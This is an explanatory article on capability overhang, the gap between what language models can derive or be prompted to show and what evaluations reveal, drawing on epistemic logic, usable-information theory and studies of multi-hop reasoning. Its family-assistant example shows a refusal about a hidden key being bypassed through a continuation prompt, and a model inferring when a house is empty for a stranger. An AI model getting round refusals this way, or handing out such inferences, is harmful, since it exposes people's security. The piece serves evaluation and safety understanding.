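# Capability overhang: what an AI model could work out beyond what it has stored, and why tests miss it

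## What does "capability overhang" mean?

Capability overhang is the difference between what an artificial intelligence (AI) model could do or work out, given specified resources, and what tests have so far shown it doing. People mostly use the term for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models store many facts and methods, and can sometimes use them to work out answers that nobody put into them and nobody has checked for. The difference matters because developers and governments rely largely on test results to judge whether a model is safe to release.

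### How developers build and test a model

A language model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that does come next. Pretraining repeats this process across the whole body of text and produces a base model. Developers track progress with log-perplexity, the model's average prediction error per token on text it has not seen. The error on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so a lower log-perplexity means better predictions.

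A model learns arithmetic and chemistry to the extent that they help it predict text. Nobody writes them into the weights. *AI governance challenges part 1*, a guide for policymakers from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes this as "grown, not built" and concludes that researchers can find out what a model does only by watching it in use or by testing it.

A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since documents contain both. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more probable. Reinforcement learning produced reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. These steps use inference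 compute, the computation a model does while answering.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. A tester may reword the prompt, allow more inference compute, train the model a little further, or place it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, calls these techniques "post-training enhancements", whether they change the model's weights or only how people use it. It considers their effect on performance poorly understood.

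Some developers describe post-training as a whole in the same terms. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a deliberately simplified account in which a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, then uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to elicit the model's latent capabilities. Pachocki also published a graph of OpenAI's log-perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. If he is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If post-training only elicits abilities, a base model of GPT-4's quality already held most of what GPT-5.2 could do, and no test in 2023 had shown it.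 The overhang in 2023 was much smaller if post-training also creates abilities. The graph doesn't show which is true, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz, who reports this doubt, doesn't share it.

Testing before release mainly uses benchmarks and red teams. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models face the same questions. The score may be the share of tasks solved in one attempt, or pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A red team is a group of people or programs that conducts an open-ended search for harmful or unexpected behaviour. A benchmark covers only the tasks its makers wrote down, while a red team is limited by its members' ideas and time.

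### Where the term comes from

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, did much to popularize the term through his newsletter, Import AI. People usually cite his March 2023 comment on GPT-4, but he had already used the phrase in November 2022, two days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

In *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) discussed a list by the researcher Jason Wei of 137 "emergent" abilities, meaning tasks at which smaller models do very badly and larger ones, beyond some size, do much better. The list included arithmetic, college medicine and Swahili proverbs. Clark observed that people knew of these abilities only because somebody had built a dataset and run models on it, and he asked about the abilities for which nobody had thought to build one. He concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think", and that the techniques for exploring them were immature.

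The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't indicate how large the overhang is. Wei's list compares small and large models on tasks that people did test. It shows that surprises happen, but we can't use it to estimate how many more there would be on tasks nobody has tested, and there might be few.

The underlying idea was a little older. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper co-written by Clark, had contrasted two effects of scaling up a model: its overall prediction error falls smoothly and predictably, but particular abilities appear unpredictably. GPT-4 was later a conspicuous example of both. OpenAI's technical report on the model (2023) described forecasting aspects of its performance from much smaller training runs and checking the forecasts against the finished system. Clark's complaint was about everything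 those forecasts didn't cover.

Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that GPT-4 "has a capability overhang", as GPT-3 had. He pointed to large jumps on hard benchmarks, the model's new ability to take in images, and the much longer texts it could handle at once. Together these allowed more combinations of uses than OpenAI or its partners could have tried before release. He called the applications then on show "the comparatively dumb ones" and said users would find better ones over the following months and years. He added that the full range of possible misuse was unknown for the same reason.

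Clark was giving an informed observer's judgement in a newsletter and had not measured anything. His judgement is consistent with the system card, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4. The card describes its scope as narrower than the range of abilities the model could be used to unlock, and expressly leaves out custom fine-tuning and image input. A month after GPT-4's release, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), a survey for readers outside the technical field, warned that important behaviours emerge unpredictably and that brief interactions with a model often mislead.

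### Three other uses of the word

AI forecasters were using "overhang" to mean a surplus of hardware well before Clark used the term. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software. There would then be many copies of the first such system almost at once. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a reference entry on a forum about rationality and AI, starts instead with new algorithms that use existing machines far more efficiently than the old ones did. It refers to a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Usage has never settled, and a forum post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, recommends that people define the phrase each time or drop it, after its author asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The post's preferred definition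 is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. All these versions concern idle machines or faster ways to use them, whereas Clark's concerns a model that is already running.

In January 2026 OpenAI began to use "capability overhang" for a gap in adoption. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Fortune (2026) reports that Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, said after that month's World Economic Forum in Davos that the concept had kept coming up there. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who heads the company's programme for governments, describes the overhang in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) as the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else.

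The figures come from a report of the same month, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). Among subscribers to the same paid plan, the user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Of the people who use ChatGPT each month through a paid company account, 19% have never tried its data analysis and 14% have never tried its reasoning. *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on the German technology site heise online, objects that such numbers cannot establish a gain in productivity, let alone a causal one. More importantly for this subject, a footnote in OpenAI's report concedes that comparing heavy users with typical ones does not measure the most the tools can do.

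In the adoption sense, that ceiling is roughly known, and the problem is that most people stay far below it. Clark's point was that nobody knows where the ceiling is. If testers had mapped a model's every ability but nobody used it, the model would have an enormous overhang in OpenAI's sense and none in Clark's. The two senses are related because heavy and inventive use is one way people find abilities that the developer missed. OpenAI also made this observation in its January statement.

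The concept closest to Clark's meaning is the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's measured performance and its performance under better elicitation. If a model solves 30 of 100 programming problems when it must answer at once, and 55 when it may run its code and try again, the gap is 25 problems. An elicitation gap can exist only on a test that somebody has set. Capability overhang includes these gaps but also covers tasks that nobody has set, so closing every gap on every existing benchmark would not eliminate it.

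### Said, stored and derivable

Suppose a family trains a small AI assistant on its messages and calendars. If someone asks when the son goes swimming, the assistant answers that he goes on Thursdays and that his father takes him. Any sensible test will record this answer.

The assistant also stores the hiding place of the spare key, which the mother once mentioned in a message. It refuses to answer when someone asks where the key is, because the family's post-training taught it to refuse questions about security. But if someone gives it the opening words of the mother's old message and asks it to continue, it produces the location, the flowerpot by the back door. The fact was already in the weights, and a better prompt brought it out. Stored knowledge that a model does not readily output is the easiest example of the elicitation gap to picture.

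On Thursdays the mother works at the hospital from noon to eight, and the grandmother, who lives with the family, plays cards from two until six. Father and son leave for the pool at 3.45 and are home by 5.30. Together, these facts show that the house is empty every Thursday from 3.45 to 5.30, though no message gives those hours. That answer is a derivable capability: the model doesn't store it but can reach it by combining what it does store, given enough steps, attempts or tools. Skills can be derivable too. The assistant might write a note in the father's style asking the neighbour to let a plumber in, though the father never wrote one.

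Suppose the family wants to let a building contractor use the assistant, and asks a friend to check it first. She lists the secrets it must not reveal: the key, the alarm code and the dates of the summer holiday. The family applies unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge. She then tries every phrasing she can think of, and the assistant passes because it reveals nothing on the list. The contractor then asks it for a table showing where each member of the household is during each hour of a Thursday, with the hours when nobody is home marked.

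Her test was a sound check of stored facts, but the family wanted to keep a burglar from learning when to come. Unlearning does not easily fix this, because the swimming lesson, the card game and the hospital shifts reveal the answer, and an assistant that doesn't know about them is of little use to the family.

She could also have missed the answer by allowing the model too few steps. She might have asked when the house is empty, but insisted on an immediate reply and got a wrong one. A longer run would fix that error, but no amount of computing time would help if she had never thought to ask the question.

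Release decisions about language models have the same structure, but the stakes are higher. A developer that wants to rule out help with a weapon can test whether the model recites the dangerous instructions. A clean result shows only that the model did not produce them in that test. The model might still be able to work out equivalent instructions from ordinary chemistry or biology, which no developer would want to remove.

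If OpenAI's account of its own work is accurate, models have already reached answers absent from their training text. Pachocki writes for OpenAI that the company had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began to get one result after another that he calls groundbreaking. As far as mathematicians know, an open problem has no recorded solution for a model to recall. OpenAI found this ability because it was already testing for it. Pachocki expects further abilities from models with even lower log-perplexity, but writes that "we may not be testing for them today".

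People disagree about how much overhang of this kind current models have. One commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* doubts that the part better elicitation would expose has grown recently, and notes that trying to elicit narrow superhuman skills from existing systems has achieved little so far. The same commenter finds it plausible that a decent amount of effort could get models to give much more help with biological weapons than they now appear to. Such a discovery would give a company reason to restrict access to a model it runs on its own servers, but copies of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, would already be in circulation.

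## Does knowing the premises amount to knowing what follows from them?

The family's assistant stored facts about a swimming lesson, a card game and a hospital shift, which together imply when the house is empty. Whether the assistant already knew those hours depends on what knowing requires. In one standard philosophical model, anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. This is plainly false of people, who have limited time and work out only some of the consequences. It is also false of language models, so a claim about what a model could derive has to specify how much work it may do.

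### Closure and logical omniscience

Philosophers call a body of knowledge deductively closed if it contains everything that follows logically from its members. Many defend only a weaker principle. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles*, somebody who knows that grass is green, and knows that this entails "grass is green or the sky is blue", also knows the longer statement. Even this principle has critics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The epistemic closure principle* (2008) notes. But it is modest, because it applies only when the person has already recognized that one statement follows from the other. Recognizing this is usually the hard part, and full deductive closure doesn't require it.

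Full closure holds in the model of knowledge in Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the founding text of epistemic logic according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, Hintikka divides all possible scenarios into those compatible with what a person knows and those incompatible with it. The person knows a statement if it is true in every compatible scenario. Anything that follows from what the person knows is also true in every compatible scenario, so the person counts as knowing it however long the proof is. A student who has learned the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience.

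Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, offered a solution that he also considered more practical for computers. According to *Levesque*, a web page from Oxford's computer science department, an agent has a fairly small set of explicit beliefs and an infinite set of implicit ones, which includes all the logical consequences of the explicit ones. For the family's assistant, the swimming lesson would be an explicit belief and the empty hours an implicit one. This is close to the distinction between stored and derivable, but the implicit set is far too large to be useful for testing, because it includes conclusions that would take longer than the age of the universe to reach and doesn't separate them from those one step away.

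In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he thinks an account of knowledge should consider how much computation an answer takes. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by computing (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9, but most can't find the prime factors of 1591 so easily, although the answer has the same content. Aaronson therefore suggests that knowing is often a matter of having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. A person can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring.

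Aaronson argues that being able to combine the methods they know does not make people omniscient, and he cites a 1965 result by Alan Cobham. Cobham started with a few basic operations, including addition and multiplication, and allowed a reasoner to feed the result of one into another and to repeat steps in a restricted way. Such a reasoner can compute exactly what a computer can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. If no polynomial-time method for factoring exists, a reasoner could master all of these methods and still be unable to factor large numbers.

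In Aaronson's example, asking whether 432,150 is composite (has factors other than itself and 1) is a case of a problem that people find very hard, which is telling whether a large number is composite. It is also a case of an easy problem, because any number above 10 that ends in 0 is divisible by 10. A person gets the answer quickly only after noticing the final 0. Aaronson concedes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of omniscience in general. Still, his example suggests that rewording a prompt can change a model's score partly because the model may have a suitable method but fail to recognize that the question calls for it.

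### The factors of 10403

The number 10403 is the product of the primes 101 and 103. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, so 10403 fixes both factors. Claude Shannon's theory of information measures in bits how much a message reduces uncertainty, and it assumes a recipient with unlimited computing power. For such a recipient, the uncertainty about the factors, given the product, is zero:

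H(101 and 103 | 10403) = 0

Telling this recipient the factors therefore adds no Shannon information.

Someone factoring 10403 by hand could divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes, and would find the first exact division at 101, on the 26th attempt. Someone who notices that 10403 is 102² − 1, which equals (102 − 1)(102 + 1), would finish almost at once. So even for one fixed number, the amount of work depends on which methods the reasoner has.

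The shortcut works because 101 and 103 are so close together. For large numbers whose factors are chosen with care, no fast method is known for ordinary computers. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, or 90,000 for two 300-digit primes. Recovering those primes from their product by trial division would mean testing divisors up to about 10³⁰⁰. The best method that Aaronson cites still takes a number of steps that grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of *n*. He notes that most internet encryption relied on this gap when he wrote, although nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. An eavesdropper who intercepts such a product has all the Shannon information about its factors but no known fast way to find them.

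### Information for reasoners with limits

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed Shannon's measure to take account of the reasoner. They begin with a set *V* of prediction methods that the reasoner is able to use. The reasoner has to predict *Y*, either with no clue or after seeing *X*, and pays −log *p* for giving probability *p* to the correct answer, the same penalty that log-perplexity averages over tokens. *H*ᵥ is the lowest average penalty that any method in *V* achieves. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction that *X* brings:

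*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Suppose *Y* is the smaller factor of a product *X*, and there are 1,024 equally likely candidates. Before seeing *X*, the uncertainty about *Y* is 10 bits. If *V* contains a working method for factoring, seeing *X* removes all the uncertainty, so the usable information is 10 bits. If the methods in *V* can only rule out half of the candidates, it is 1 bit, and if they can't rule out any, it is zero. When *V* contains every possible function, V-information becomes ordinary Shannon information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also notes.

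V-information differs from Shannon's information mainly in that computation can increase it. In Shannon's theory, no processing of a message can make it more informative about anything else. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in code. A reader who understands English but cannot break the code learns almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it, and then learns a lot. V-information also depends on direction. Two primes provide high V-information about their product, but for large primes and any feasible set of methods, the product provides almost none about the primes.

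Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much a learner with limited computing time can take from a body of data. Among all programs that can predict the data *X* within a time limit *T*, they pick the program *P* that minimizes

|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. The length of the program that minimizes the sum is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the learner can extract. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the learner. A string from a good random-number generator has almost no epiplexity, even though a short program produced it.

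One test of the idea used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off, that update by a fixed rule according to their own state and their neighbours'. A language model had to predict the row after 48 updates from the starting row. It learned the task quickly with one rule and made no progress with a second. With a third, it kept improving as it used more computing time, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so the differences came from what happens when the rules are run. Another experiment hid some of the starting cells, and the computing needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number hidden. That pattern is consistent with a model trying every possible combination of values for the hidden cells.

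These results support the claim that running a simple process can produce something new to learn, but they don't measure an overhang. Finzi and colleagues usually estimate epiplexity from how a model's error falls during training, and call the simplest version of this estimate a heuristic. They also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. Epiplexity describes a dataset and V-information describes a prediction problem, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know which tasks it can do.

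### Derivable capability within a budget

Let D(*M*, *B*, *p*) be the set of tasks that model *M* solves with probability at least *p*, given resources *B*. *B* includes the number of tokens the model may write, the number of attempts it gets, and the tools it may use. Derivable capability in the strict sense is D without the tasks whose answers the model merely recalls. The capability overhang is the part of D that tests have not yet shown.

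We can't say what a model could derive until we fix *B* and *p*. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. If *p* = 0.5, the problem is outside D with one attempt but inside it with 35, because the chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. If *p* = 0.95, the same model needs 149 attempts. A higher *p* can only remove tasks from D, and a larger budget can only add them, provided the model may leave spare resources unused.

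Counting attempts in this way assumes that someone can recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. This is easy for factoring, since anyone can multiply the proposed factors. Checking a proposed drug may take years, in which case the budget should specify who does the checking. The budget should also list the help allowed in the prompt, because nearly any model can solve nearly any task if the prompt may contain the answer. Insisting on an immediate reply, as the family's friend might have done, sets a very small budget.

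### Fish oil and chess

People drew new conclusions from old texts long before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much. He had compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. The premises were in print, but the two groups of articles did not cite each other, and nobody had published the conclusion. Reaching it mostly required seeing which articles belonged together.

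Unlike the factors of 10403, this conclusion did not follow with certainty. The articles made a benefit plausible, but it still had to be tested in patients. Swanson later reported that a controlled trial at Albany Medical College had concluded that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients were randomly assigned to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo, and neither they nor the researchers knew who was taking which. Swanson reasonably took the result as support for his hypothesis, though the trial was small. For a language model, too, it matters whether "solving" such a task means proposing a promising hypothesis or a correct one. A tester can judge immediately whether a hypothesis is promising, but may not be able to check whether it is true.

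The rules of chess are all the premises needed to work out perfect play. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with these rules and a learning procedure. It became better than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the procedure are both short, yet the finished program stores megabytes of information in its weights. Shannon's information theory doesn't explain well where this information came from, because all of it followed from the rules, the procedure and the random numbers used along the way. Producing the program from them took thousands of hours of computation on specialized chips. Even so, AlphaZero did not settle whether White can force a win, which the rules also determine. Aaronson gives 10⁶⁰ steps as a rough figure for computing perfect play.

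AlphaZero is limited evidence about language models because its weights changed as it played, whereas D concerns a finished model whose weights stay fixed. AlphaZero's later skill counts as a derivable capability of the untrained network only if *B* includes all that training. The case shows that computation can turn a few rules into great skill, but not that a chatbot can do this while it answers a question.

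### Does every model overhang without limit?

A critic might say that derivable capability, defined like this, has no limit. A model that can follow simple written rules can in principle carry out any computation, given enough time and room for notes. It could find every provable theorem by checking all possible proofs in order of length. A weak model and a strong one would then both have unlimited derivable capability, so the term would be useless for describing either.

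With unlimited resources, knowing the premises would largely amount to knowing what follows from them, but nobody has unlimited resources. Kurt Gödel considered limited search in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, asking how quickly a machine could find proofs up to a given length. As Aaronson explains, trying every string of 1,000 bits would take until long after the universe had decayed into black holes and radiation. Such searches are impossible once the budget *B* is a number of tokens or dollars, and a model that finds a proof in a thousand steps is then very different from one that must try everything. Reliability also limits what a model can work out. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake, so it also needs a way to catch its own errors.

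Setting a budget resolves the objection, but it makes every statement about an overhang temporary. As computing gets cheaper, the same thousand dollars buys more attempts, so *D* grows even if the model's weights stay the same. This matters most for open-weight models already in circulation. Choosing *B* also means judging who will use the model and how hard they will try.

Some tasks are impossible for a model, however much computing time it has, because it lacks a necessary fact. If the family never wrote down the alarm code, the assistant cannot work it out by reasoning. It could still find a four-digit code if it had access to the keypad and 10,000 attempts, so the budget should include tools as well as computing time.

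### Inner and outer boundaries

In the single-author preprint *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) bases a formal theory on the difference between missing information and missing resources. Structural capability is everything that a system's information and tools would allow it to do. Finite capability is the part it can achieve within a given budget, so it is closely related to D. In one example, the correct answer depends on whether two random bits are equal. A system that sees only one of them is right half the time, however long it reasons, but it could be right every time if it also saw the other.

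Liu proposes that testers can enclose a system's finite capability between an inner and an outer boundary. The inner boundary is the behaviour that testers have already brought out, plus mixtures of that behaviour. To find the outer boundary, they give the system a series of test tasks and use each one to work out an upper limit on how well it could do. The system's actual capability lies between the two boundaries, and testers can stop when the gap is small enough.

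The outer boundary is the difficult one, because it is valid only if the testers know, for each task, that they have come within a stated margin of the best the system can do at that budget. In practice, this margin is usually what they are trying to find out. If they prompt the system badly without realizing it, they will draw the outer boundary too tightly and leave some of the system's abilities outside it. The inner boundary amounts to a careful record of what tests have shown, which testers can already keep.

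Liu's formula for a sufficient number of tests also gives a discouraging result, more than 10²⁵ for ten yes-or-no questions and a tolerance of 0.05. This is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough. For open-ended use, he shows that the remaining error on yes-or-no decisions is, in the worst case, half the share of use that falls outside the tested tasks. If testers cover the 1,000 most common tasks, and these make up 60% of use, the error can still be 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That fits Clark's complaint about abilities nobody has looked for. But the calculation allows behaviour on each task to be unrelated to behaviour on all the others, which is too pessimistic for a model that uses the same arithmetic in many places.

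Some of the theory's predictions could hardly fail. For example, it predicts that a fixed extra amount of computing eventually brings almost no further gain, which follows from the definitions because error cannot fall below zero. A better prediction to test is that an upgraded system can do worse than its predecessor on some tasks at the same computing budget, even though it is capable of more in the long run. Developers can check this by repeating old tasks under the old limits, though they could think of this check without the theorem. The most useful experiment the theory suggests is to raise a model's computing budget while keeping its information and tools fixed, then add a fact or a tool while keeping the budget fixed. If only the added fact or tool helps, the model was probably missing something that more thinking would not have supplied.

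## How well do language models combine facts they have stored?

If a model can state every fact that a question requires and still gets the answer wrong, the problem isn't missing information. Since 2022, researchers have run many tests of whether models can combine facts they can state, usually only two at a time. Models often fail when they must answer at once, and do much better when they are allowed to write out the intermediate step first. Most of these experiments date from before 2025 and used models that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence of why the failures happen than of how often current models fail.

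### The compositionality gap

The question "In what year was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" takes two hops, first to identify the author as John Boyne and then to recall that Boyne was born in 1971. Boyne is the bridge entity, the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often answered both component questions correctly but got the combined question wrong. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, among those whose components it can answer. If a model knows both components of 100 questions and answers 60 of the combined questions correctly, its gap is 40%.

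Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test with newer models and 18 kinds of task, including arithmetic and translation. In one task, the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word. Each prompt contained ten solved examples followed by a new question, and ordinary models had to answer immediately. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters (weights) failed on 20% to 100% of the combined questions whose components it could answer, depending on the task. Across tasks, how often it got all the components right did not correlate with how often it also got the combination right. This suggests that it is hard to estimate what a model can derive from a list of what it stores, at least for small models that answer at once.

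Larger models did better. On four of the tasks, with 100 questions each, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. All of that improvement came by 70 billion parameters. Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared two reasoning models with ordinary models of the same generation:

| Developer | Ordinary model | Gap | Reasoning model | Gap |
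|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini | 18% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |

Written reasoning helped, but even the reasoning models failed on a substantial share of questions whose components they could answer. Some of these failures may come from the test, which allowed only 2,000 reasoning tokens and accepted only exact matches, so a correct Spanish synonym would count as an error. Khandelwal and Pavlick also can't explain why o4-mini improved so much, because OpenAI hasn't published how it works.

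### Why one pass is harder than several

A language model consists of a stack of layers that always run in the same order. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers. To produce each token, the software runs the text so far through the whole stack once.

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" in one pass, a model must first identify the performer as John Lennon in one layer, then use that result in a later layer to look up his wife, Yoko Ono. If the model stores the fact about Lennon's marriage only in a layer before the one that identifies him, it can't use that fact, because the pass can't return to earlier layers.

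If the model may write out steps before answering, it can begin with "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon." On the next pass, the first layer receives the name as input, so every layer can use it, including the one that stores whom Lennon married. The model has split one two-hop question into two one-hop questions, each with its own pass through the layers.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the one-pass version of this process inside Llama 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. Replacing "Superstition" with another song weakened the trace of Wonder in the model's internal calculations in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. When they artificially strengthened the trace, the model's answer moved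 closer in about 60% of cases to the one it gave when asked directly about Wonder's mother. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

Larger models identified the bridge entity more often but were no better at using it for the second lookup. Results also varied widely by type of question. For up to 23% of the types, Yang and colleagues found signs of both lookups in more than 80% of cases.

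A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined facts. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside the small Llama 3 model, they saw it find the opposite of a word before translating that opposite into Spanish. But when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, so it seems to have gone straight from the film to the year.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoided this problem by using invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question and its answer, so the models could learn what such questions require. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

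All four models learned the separate facts. They answered the unseen combined questions with good accuracy when they could write out their steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. A test that required immediate answers would therefore have missed this ability, even though the models needed to write only a sentence or so to use it.

Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the order of the layers caused the failures. If layer order were the only obstacle, and models stored facts in random layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy would be around 50%, well above what they observed. They also trained a Llama 3 model to learn the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones. Its immediate answers stayed close to chance, so layer order can't be the whole explanation.

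Balesni and colleagues suspect a second obstacle. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer when it is trained on Russ's marriage, but to recognize "Hay" in a question when it is trained on Hay's birthplace. The internal pattern that works for producing the name may work poorly for looking something up. Writing the name down would solve this, since the name then becomes part of the model's input. The researchers present this as speculation, and another of their results is hard to explain. They trained Llama 3 on invented facts about real things, such as that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. The model could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without first writing down the intermediate answer, it correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions, or roughly 30% of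 those for which it could probably recall both facts. It also combined two invented facts more easily when they had appeared in the same training document.

### Training for much longer

Some networks do learn to combine facts in one pass if training continues long enough. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small eight-layer network on an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. The training data included all the single facts and some of the conclusions that follow from combining two of them. After about 14,000 steps, the network reproduced over 99% of the training data but had got at most 9.2% of unseen conclusions right. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call such a late improvement grokking.

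Inspecting the network's internals showed that early in training, it mostly memorized each conclusion as a separate fact. Later it developed a two-stage process, in which the lower layers found the bridge entity (the one that links the two facts) and the upper layers looked up the second fact. This stores the data more compactly, but the network needs a second copy of some facts in its upper layers. It makes that copy only for facts that have served as the second step in some training example. When a conclusion depended on facts that the network had only seen individually, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

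A higher ratio of conclusions to single facts sped up learning, but more data of the same kind didn't. With 18 conclusions for each fact, the network reached 96.7% on unseen conclusions before it had finished memorizing its training data. It was also better at comparing two entities, even with facts it had only seen on their own. This fits the explanation, because neither lookup in a comparison depends on the other.

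Developers can't count on ordinary text to provide such training, because it may state a fact many times without ever combining it with others. Written reasoning also has limits. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro a task that required searching through many possible chains of facts. Both did badly however the researchers prompted them, even when they could retrieve the facts rather than recall them. A small network trained to the point of grokking was almost perfect. Both large models predate reasoning models, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

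### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can fail even when a question involves just one fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They worded each of 30 facts in 30 ways, always with the description before the name. The model then produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When they trained it on facts with the name first and then gave it the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not stored even a weak link from description to name that a better prompt could bring out.

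GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. Some of these failures may have been refusals, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals. But base models from the Llama family, which had no such training, were also better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

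The models could reverse a statement if it was in the prompt. They failed only when they had to use a fact from their weights, and this failure depends on how developers train them. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversals.

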